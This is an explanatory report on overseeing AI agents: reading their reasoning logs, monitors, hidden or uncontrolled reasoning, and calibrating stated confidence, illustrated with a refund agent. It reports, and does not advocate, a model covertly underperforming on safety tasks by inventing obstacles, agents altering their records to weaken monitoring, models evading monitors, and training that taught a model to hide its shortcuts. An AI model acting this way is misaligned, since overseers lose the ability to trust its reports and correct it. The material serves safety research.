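A monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, then scored transcripts for signs of tailoring. It scored a tailored answer higher than an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the reasoning in the transcripts improved this by one or two points when the information was in the user's message and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool.

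Telling the models to attribute information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between messages and tools for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about information in the user's message.

The experiment differs from real agent work in two ways. The researchers wrote the tool calls in advance instead of letting the models choose them, and the answers were opinions, not actions. The criterion was also strict, since a model that mentioned the user's outlook without stating a decision to follow it did not pass. Still, the direction was the same for every model, and the kettle agent received its order record and policy through the same channel that the experiment tested. If the order record had contained a note reading "valued customer, keep happy", the agent might well have acted on it without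 saying so. The harness would have a copy of the note if content capture was on.

### What the provider sends back

A company can store all of a model's reasoning if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, but with a closed model it can store only what the provider returns. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the main providers' documentation in May 2026.

| Provider | Reasoning available to the customer |
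|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, depending on the model and the setting |
| OpenAI | A summary and a count of reasoning tokens, but not the original text |
| Google | A view of the model's thinking beside its response, in the Agent Studio console |

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models returned no reasoning by default, so a company could lose its reasoning records by switching models. Duzan and Stickland received only summaries of the reasoning from Claude 4.5 models, not the full text. An interface can also return encrypted reasoning, which the harness can store and send back with the next call but can't read.

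A summary of an agent's reasoning can also omit the reason for a decision. A summary of the kettle agent's reasoning could easily leave out "The first result covers this" because the remark is short and casual. The same problem affects research on closed models. If Dhoot had only summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning, some of the reasons that seemed to be missing may have been in the full text.

An empty reasoning field is therefore ambiguous. The model may have answered without reasoning, the provider may have withheld the text, or the company may have turned capture off. A log should record which form of reasoning the harness requested, which form it received, and the number of reasoning tokens. If the field is empty but the count is 800, the model did reason, and either the provider withheld the text or the company didn't capture it.

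The agent's final message is a poor substitute for its reasoning text. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgements of the hints in their answers. A simpler explanation is that people who ask a multiple-choice question want only the answer. In either case, a company that stores only final messages loses most of the acknowledgements.

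### How much weight a stated reason deserves

Giving a monitor an agent's reasoning doesn't always help it. Exame reports a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it had only a record of the actions, and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records in the comparison, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The agent's justifications may have persuaded the monitor, which is the risk that led Anthropic to hide such justifications from Claude Code's classifier.

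A company can reduce this risk by running two monitors, one that sees only the actions and one that also sees the reasoning, and investigating if either raises a flag. The agent's explanation could then lead to a flag, but it couldn't clear one raised on the actions alone. Running both monitors also produces more false alarms.

Finding a reason in the text and failing to find one are not equally informative to an investigator. Suppose a customer wrote "your colleague already approved this", and the shop thinks there is a 50% chance that the remark influenced the refund. Suppose also that the agent cites such remarks 2% of the time when they had no influence. The table shows how the shop should revise its estimate after reading the reasoning, for two invented rates at which the agent cites remarks that did influence it.

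| How often the agent mentions a remark that influenced it | Chance of influence if it mentions the remark | Chance of influence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93% | 43% |
| 90% | 98% | 9% |

A mention is strong evidence in both rows, but silence is good evidence only in the second. At a mention rate of 25%, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average in Anthropic's test, silence lowers the shop's estimate only from 50% to 43%.

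Published rates range from below 2% in the reward-hacking test to about 90% for the best model in Young's, so the shop can't assume it's in the second row. It can measure its own rate by running 200 old requests through the agent with and without the colleague's supposed approval, using simulated tools. The result would apply only to that model, system prompt and kind of remark, so the shop would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

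## Whether written reasoning is becoming less informative

A mention rate measured on this year's model may not hold for next year's. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), which had signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, Korbak and colleagues argued that reading a model's reasoning was a promising but possibly fragile way to catch an intention to misbehave. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) went further in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026). After interviewing 25 experts and reviewing the literature, Taylor and colleagues concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened.

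In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) followed that forecast with results from pre-release tests of frontier models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Solving problems without writing the steps

A model that must write out its working to solve a problem leaves a record of its reasoning, but it doesn't have to leave one if it can do the work internally.

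AISI measured this by giving models maths problems to solve without writing their working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before managed problems that would take about six minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are for a person, and the model answers much faster.

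An outside test gives a similar but less precise result. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers ran Astra on their own tasks, including puzzles and causal reasoning, to find the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. They estimate this is probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of eight minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task. Astra came out in September 2026, but the same team had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

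A person could decide the kettle refund in a minute or two. If the skill carries over from maths to reading a refund policy, even the six-minute models could have made that decision without writing anything, so a blank reasoning field was always possible for it. Likewise, 40-minute models could do work such as comparing an applicant's history with a job description without writing anything. However, Dhoot found that models usually wrote down calculations they could have done silently.

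On a longer job, however, such as tracing a database failure for the equivalent of two working days, an agent still has to keep notes somewhere, and its tool calls leave their own records.

### Choosing what the reasoning shows

A model that writes a lot may still be able to choose what to leave out. Researchers call this controllability, and they measure it by giving the model an instruction about its reasoning and checking whether it complies. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a genetics question that the model must work through without using the word "chromosome". A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't keep one word out of its reasoning on request would probably struggle to keep a plan out of it.

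OpenAI published the first large test in March 2026. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a question from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning. The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, according to Business Standard. Scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%.

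The models had often understood the instruction and failed anyway. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had already written it and then wrote it four more times. The same models did far better when the instruction applied to their final answer, with scores of about 38% to 69% in The Decoder's account. (The Decoder also gives a higher top score for reasoning, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which conflicts with OpenAI's figure.)

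Six months later, OpenAI's results for Astra looked very different. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports them with the scores of two earlier models.

| Model | Reasoning length | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 models, March 2026 | Not limited to one range | 0.1% to 15.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
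| GPT-6 Astra | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

Models control short reasoning more easily than long reasoning, so the March range isn't a fair baseline for Astra's 60.9%. The last three rows are a better comparison because the length is the same. In those rows, the score rises 36-fold from GPT-5.5 to Astra.

AISI's December tests suggest the same trend. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content they had been told to omit, but they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models explicitly instructed to omit content, and it gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. In a separate simulation, where a monitor saw only the models' actions, recent models got past it more often than earlier ones.

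Astra's 60.9% measures obedience to odd instructions, not the share of its reasoning that nobody can trust. Such obedience is only loosely related to how well monitoring works. *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship between controllability and monitors' success across 12 models changed with the kind of instruction and test. A later OpenAI study found that models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in separate trials, according to Инк, a Russian business publication.

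OpenAI makes a similar argument in its system card for Astra. The company has seen no sign of Astra hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, and its worrying results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It suggests that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is less reassuring for a shop than for a research laboratory, because granting a refund needs little reasoning.

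OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present. A company that mentions its logging in the agent's instructions may therefore get less reasoning to log. The Agent Execution Record could have the same problem, because it asks the agent to fill in fields that are plainly meant for a reviewer.

### An unexplained drop in Astra's work

In another case involving Astra, nobody had told the model to hide anything. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers noticed that on safety and alignment work, Astra added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour.

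OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the purpose was safety research and about 16% when it was improving capabilities. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that Astra was pursuing a strategy. He thought it more likely that the model judged the tasks questionable and avoided refusing openly. That explanation fits the effect of the "be careful" instruction fairly well. The reasoning sometimes included a brief ethical doubt, which could serve as a clue, but a reviewer searching the logs for a stated decision would have found very little. The researchers noticed the problem in the quality of the work and confirmed it by comparing results.

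In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, Financial Express reports. This may well reflect better behaviour, but if a monitor relies partly on written reasoning, a model whose reasoning reveals less will also produce fewer flags, so the count alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Better prediction and less writing

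Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes in OpenAI's own development process. They measured how well a model solves problems without written reasoning and how well it controls the reasoning it writes. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved problem-solving without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers describe both measures as imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

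The pretraining result is the hardest to do anything about. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, and developers measure its progress by its average loss:

loss = −average of ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so both fall as predictions improve. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's main set of test data. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have the same loss. OpenAI expects new abilities to appear as models reach a loss of roughly 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 50% for each correct token.

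In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, posted on 5 December, draganover (2026) gathers evidence that lower perplexity, which means better prediction of text, goes with more unwritten reasoning. The post asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. A plausible reason for the link is that some tokens are hard to predict without working out the answer first. To predict the number after "the total is", a model has to calculate the total before it writes anything. If the link holds, a company can't avoid the problem just by being careful in later training, because better prediction is one of the main things that make its models more useful.

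The effect of reinforcement learning is less settled. In the March test, the controllability of a small open model, OLMo, fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on maths. The November study found that reinforcement learning can raise controllability. Both findings may be right. Maths training rewards whatever gets the answer, while training on a wide range of tasks also rewards following instructions, which a model might then do in its reasoning too. This explanation is a guess. The practical lesson is only that the amount of reinforcement learning doesn't by itself predict whether controllability will rise or fall.

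### More computation between tokens

Architecture has attracted more public argument than pretraining. An ordinary language model passes its input through a fixed stack of layers once before writing a token, while a looped model repeats some of those layers several times. Each extra pass lets the model compute more without producing any text, so Redwood Research (2026) warns that such designs could quickly make reasoning much harder to monitor. It has the same concern about agents that exchange internal numerical states instead of written messages.

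The Information reported two days before Astra's release that the model used a looped design, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese article on the dispute from 华尔街见闻. Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said that the loss of monitorability came from greater intelligence, not changes in architecture, according to Gizmodo. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of the chain of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

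Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also doubts that looping is the cause. He argues that stronger models need to write out less reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, but nobody takes this as evidence of hidden reasoning in Sol.

Raschka's argument explains shorter reasoning well, but it doesn't explain Astra's much greater control over what it writes. Pachocki's figure limits how much of the change could come from depth alone, but OpenAI's November study lists architecture among the things that improve unwritten reasoning, so it seems too strong to say that design plays no part. Someone who reads the shop's refund logs faces the same gap whatever caused it. The cause matters more for the next generation of models, because a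 developer can choose how many times a model loops.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this question directly by varying the number of loops in two open models from the Ouro family across eight tasks. For most tasks, the amount of written reasoning stayed about the same, and changes in its length between four and eight loops did not significantly track changes in monitorability. This suggests that counting reasoning tokens is a poor way to tell whether the text has become more or less informative.

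### Why a cleaner log was a worse one

Developers can also damage written reasoning by accident. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning as well. The number of shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

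Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores better, whether or not it is honest. If the penalty for taking a shortcut depends on what the reasoning contains, a model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut, which may mean losing the reward for finishing the task, or by continuing to take the shortcut but no longer writing about it.

Suppose the shop trained its refund agent with a similar penalty, and the agent kept skipping the date check as often as before. The numbers below are invented.

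| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds made without a date check | 100 | 100 |
| Reasoning mentions skipping it | 80 | 30 |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 20 | 70 |

The shop would be paying just as many bad refunds and would have lost the clue in 50 of them, but a manager who searched the reasoning for skipped checks would report an improvement of more than 60%. The harness's record of which checks ran would show 100 in both columns. It is the only one of these records that the agent didn't learn to change in response to the penalty.

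Accidents like this don't always have a visible effect. OpenAI discovered that it had mistakenly graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The strength of the pressure probably matters, and Google's penalty targeted the behaviour its developers wanted to see.

Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't remove all of the pressure on it either. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other sources. For example, the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so a habit it learns for graded answers can spread to ungraded reasoning. The paper adds that reasoning can also become less monitorable when the reward doesn't match what the developer wants.

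### Other ways to oversee a model

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* examined four other sources of evidence: a model's behaviour, its internal activity, the design of its memory, and training that encourages it to be honest.

Behaviour in tests is the most familiar of these, but it has a growing weakness. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would at work. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. According to Exame, an OpenAI study of six models found such suspicions written down in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions it examined. Researchers know about these suspicions mainly because the models write them down, so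 a future drop in the rate could mean either that models suspect tests less often or that they write down their suspicions less often.

Reading a model's internal activity avoids relying on what the model writes. OpenAI's activation probes do this but raise many false alarms, and customers of a closed model normally have no access to its internals. Honesty training has a different limit, because a confession is still the model's own report.

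### Preserving readable reasoning

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, and some real incidents support this. 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own records and weaken monitoring of internal work, they were still open about it in their reasoning. METR found no evidence that any model had successfully falsified its reasoning. Those agents used the same generation of models that did so poorly in the tests, which suggests that models do not yet routinely conceal their reasoning even when they can.

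There is also evidence that developers can make written reasoning more informative again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. In the refund case, "The 2024 policy allows 60 days" would earn a higher reward than "This looks fine", because it would better help a reader predict what the agent would do and say. The reward is calculated without a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one.

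Their team tried this on three models with reasoning that researchers had deliberately made worse, for example by compressing it or by training the model against a monitor. The method improved monitorability in all three, and it also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models with undamaged reasoning. These were test models, and it is not yet known whether the method works on a system like Astra without reducing its performance. Even reasoning that predicts the output can leave out something that influenced it, such as an applicant's name.

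A company can also pay for more readable reasoning. Инк reports that earlier OpenAI research found a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing power for the same result, which becomes a significant cost over millions of requests.

Developers have made some commitments. OpenAI says it avoids training directly on the reasoning of its frontier models, and since GPT-5.4 Thinking it has published controllability scores alongside monitorability in its system cards. Google cited its accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI also says in its system card for Astra that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that the company doesn't say how it would define the limit.

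Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a definite milestone in oversight, such as a successor to monitoring written reasoning. This is more concrete than a promise to be careful, and it would bind companies during pretraining, where the November study found the problem starting. But any developer who stops at the limit gives an advantage to competitors who continue.

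Outsiders need data to judge whether anyone is keeping such promises. Redwood Research wants companies to publish externally verified information on how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm. The conditions form a chain, so when several indicators worsen together, the one earliest in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), some of the monitorability reporting that the 2025 paper requested goes to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, under the EU's code of practice.

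Testers' access to models' reasoning is still uneven. For a time, OpenAI asked AISI to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, according to Exame. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and warned that models from one family may share blind spots.

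## How far an agent's stated confidence can be trusted

The kettle agent gave its reasons and also reported "Confidence: 95%". A number is easier to check than a reason, because a shop can collect a few hundred claims made with 95% confidence and count how many were right.

### Three sources of a confidence value

A language model gives a probability to every token it could write next, and some providers return these probabilities with the text. The probabilities measure how expected the wording was. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" have the same meaning. A model that would almost always give this answer can therefore still give a low probability to any one way of stating it. A wrong answer can also get a high probability. Once the kettle agent has written "The order is inside the window",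 the word "Eligible" is very likely to follow, even though the window came from the wrong policy.

The harness can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which adds about one line of output. According to Lin and colleagues, models tend to give high, round numbers, and their answers can shift towards what the user seems to want.

Another option is to run the same decision several times and count how often the results agree. If seven runs out of ten grant the refund, the confidence is 70%. This measures consistency rather than correctness, so if the shop's search always lists the 2024 policy first, the agent could grant the kettle refund all ten times and still be wrong. Actions are also harder to compare than answers, because two differently worded database queries may return the same result.

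| Source | What it measures | Cost | Available from closed reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How expected the wording was | Almost nothing beyond the run itself | Often not |
| A stated number | What the model writes when asked | About one line of output | Yes |
| Repeated samples | How consistently the model decides | One extra run per sample, with simulated tools if actions have effects | Yes |

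OpenAI's interface rejects requests for logprobs (the logarithms of token probabilities) with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", according to a thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. Another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, dates the restriction back to o1-preview. In a third, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer could get the probabilities with reasoning turned off, but not while also requiring a fixed answer format. On Google's forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither model returned them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had. These are users' reports, and the rules change between versions, so a team should test the exact model it plans to use. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can read the probabilities directly.

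### Measuring calibration on ten decisions

Confidence values are calibrated if, among all claims with confidence *p*, a share *p* proves right:

P(right | confidence = *p*) = *p*

Here are ten invented decisions by the shop's agent, starting with the kettle refund. In the last column, *c* is the stated confidence, and *y* is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong.

| Decision | Stated confidence | Right? | (*c* − *y*)² |
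|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (kettle) | 95% | No | 0.9025 |
| 2 | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 6 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 7 | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| 8 | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| 9 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 10 | 60% | No | 0.36 |

The Brier score is the average of the last column:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*c* − *y*)² = 2.79 / 10 = 0.279

A lower Brier score is better, and zero is perfect. An agent that wrote 50% every time would tell us nothing about which decisions were right, yet it would score 0.25, which is better than this agent's score. The kettle refund alone accounts for almost a third of the total, because the Brier score penalises confident mistakes heavily.

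Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the decisions into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that was right. It then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (group size / *n*) × |share right − average confidence|

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
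| 80% | 4 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 2 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The total is 0.22, so the stated confidence is off by 22 percentage points on average, in this case always upwards.

Confidence values can have a low ECE and still not be useful. Six of the ten decisions were right, so an agent that wrote 60% every time would have an ECE of zero, but its figures would not help anyone choose which refunds to check. Researchers therefore also measure ranking, using AUROC. They take every pair of one right and one wrong decision and calculate how often the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The agent scores 15 out of the table's 24 pairs, or about 0.63.

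Ten decisions are far too few to measure calibration reliably. Four decisions with a stated confidence of 95% can't be exactly 95% correct, so even a perfectly calibrated agent would show a gap of at least five points in that group. Lin and colleagues warn that ECE tends to be too high when groups are small and changes with where the analyst draws the boundaries between them.

### Estimates before, during and after a task

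Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether agents can predict their own success. They chose 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that require changes to about four files on average. Agents based on three models attempted each task. Separate agents, based on the same models, then estimated the probability of success from different evidence:

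- before the work, from the task description and the existing code
- during the work, from the run so far, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps
- after the work, from the finished code change
- after the work, with an instruction to look for bugs before giving an estimate

The estimating agents could read files but not run tests, so they could not look up the result. The table compares their average estimates with the actual success rates. Some of the "before" and "told to find bugs" figures come from adding the paper's overconfidence values to the success rates.

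| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Afterwards, told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Only one of the 18 estimates is below the true rate. If a team automatically accepted finished code when the estimate was at least 70%, it would have accepted 72% of the failed attempts with the standard review.

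The estimates fell during the run, and by the 75% mark those for GPT and Claude were fairly close to the true rates. However, the estimates fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, and average confidence in the two groups stayed within five points throughout. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on the tasks it solved and by 38 on those it failed, but it would need to fall more on failures to be a useful warning. A rule that stopped a run when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones.

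Seeing the finished work did not help either. The ranking score fell from 0.62 before the work to 0.58 after it for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini, and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. On one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the early estimate was 45% because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting. The estimate rose to 82% once there was neat code to review, but the code failed.

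The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. None of the differences is statistically significant. Even if neither method were better, the early estimate would come out ahead for all three models about one time in eight, and the models worked on the same tasks, which makes agreement more likely. It is safer to conclude that reading the finished code gave no clear advantage.

Telling the reviewer to find bugs lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for all three models, for example from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, the standard reviewer assigned 85% confidence to a one-line change that looked sensible but failed. The bug-hunting reviewer assigned it 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

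For GPT, however, the instruction lowered estimates by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so it mostly subtracted a fixed amount. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failures than on successes, which would be a real improvement, but with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. A simple formula fitted to the outcomes achieved an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 without a more expensive review. This result has limited value because, when estimates barely separate successes from failures, a good formula moves nearly all of them close to the average success rate.

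Asking several models didn't solve the problem, because they were all too optimistic. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

The study covers only coding, and Gemini succeeded just 22 times, so the finer comparisons are weakly supported, but the overconfidence is too large for the sample to explain.

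### The agent's own number during a run

Kaddour and colleagues' estimates came from a second agent, so in a trace they would be inferred records. Lin and colleagues tested reported estimates by having agents answer 300 questions that required facts from more than one article and state at every step the probability that the final answer would be right.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of the questions correctly but was overconfident at every step, by about 25 points early in a run and 61 points late, though the late figure is based on only 13 estimates. Qwen2.5-32B, a much older open-weight model, answered fewer questions correctly but was better calibrated, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily give more accurate confidence figures.

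Qwen's overall error was about 0.13, but its estimates were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. When Lin and colleagues corrected all the estimates with a single formula, the overall error fell to about 0.03, but the late estimates were still much too high. A shop that corrects its agent's confidence should therefore check early and late steps separately. A formula that used only the step number had an error of about 0.05, though it was barely better than chance at ranking.

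*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence exceeded the success rate under all three of its prompting methods, though it was still somewhat useful for ranking. The paper suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already chosen. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports severe overconfidence in agents that use search, and attributes it to noise in the retrieved text. The kettle agent's search, for example, returned an official-looking policy that was two years out of date.

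### Estimating confidence from the whole run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, avoid asking the agent at all. Their method takes the token probabilities from every step and calculates 48 features of the run. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step, and others how much it varies within a step. The rest cover the first and last steps and the run's general shape, such as its length. A standard formula, logistic regression, then converts the features into a probability of success:

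confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

Here *x* is the list of features, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from earlier runs with known outcomes. The main version drops features that don't help. Because the formula is simple, a few hundred labelled runs are enough to fit it, and an engineer can see which features mattered. On difficult science questions, the most informative features came from the start and end of the run.

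The table compares this method's ECE with that of two alternatives on simple factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Temperature scaling corrects confidence using one adjustable number, also fitted to past outcomes.

| Test | Number stated by the agent | Last step's token probabilities, with temperature scaling | Whole-run method |
|---|---|---|---|
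| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.068 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.139 | 0.102 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.436 | 0.031 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison because the method it shows also learns from outcomes. Compared with that method, the improvement on the first two tests is modest. The large gain on HLE seems to come mainly from the formula learning that agents usually fail this test, since the ranking score there was only 0.64. Temperature scaling can move a confidence towards 50% but normally not past it, so it can't turn 90% into 10%. On GPQA the method did improve ranking, from 0.61 to 0.71.

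Zhang and colleagues also fitted the formula on one kind of task and used it on another.

| Fitted on | Used on | ECE | ECE if fitted on the new task | Ranking | Ranking if fitted on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
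| Seven tests together | GAIA (tasks for general assistants) | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

In the third row, the formula ranked runs as well on the new task as on the old one, but its probabilities were wrong by 50 points on average. The signs that a run might fail still applied, but the overall success rate was different. A company that moves such a formula to a new task may therefore need only enough outcomes to adjust for the new success rate, which takes much less data than building a new formula.

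The main obstacle is that the method needs token probabilities from every step, which not all models provide. Zhang and colleagues could test only models that did, such as GPT-4.1 and several open-weight models. A company whose agent runs on a closed reasoning model would be limited to features the harness already records, such as the number of steps and failed calls.

### From single steps to a whole run

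An agent can report 95% confidence at every step of a run that will probably fail. If a run has 20 steps, all of them must succeed, and each has an independent 95% chance, then the chance for the run is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To reach 90% for the run, each step would need a success rate of about 99.5%.

Independence is a strong assumption. In 100 runs of a 20-step task, each step might fail in exactly five runs. If one cause, such as an outdated policy, makes every step fail in the same five runs, the other 95 succeed. If each step fails in a different five runs, all 100 fail. Per-step reliability of 95% is therefore, on its own, compatible with any overall success rate from 0% to 95%.

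For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation *ρ*, the exact formula is:

P(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two steps each succeed 95% of the time, the chance that both succeed is 90.25% when they are independent and 95% when they always succeed or fail together. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out chores, and found that it was positive for both models they tested. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the chance that all of them would succeed.

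Multiplying the probabilities that each step succeeds, given that every earlier step did, is always valid. But an agent's stated confidence may not be that probability, because the agent may not know that an earlier step failed. The kettle agent, for example, was confident at step 4 about a refund that had already gone wrong at step 3.

If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance that a 20-step run succeeds rises to about 60%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is about 90%. Repair is possible only for mistakes that the agent can undo.

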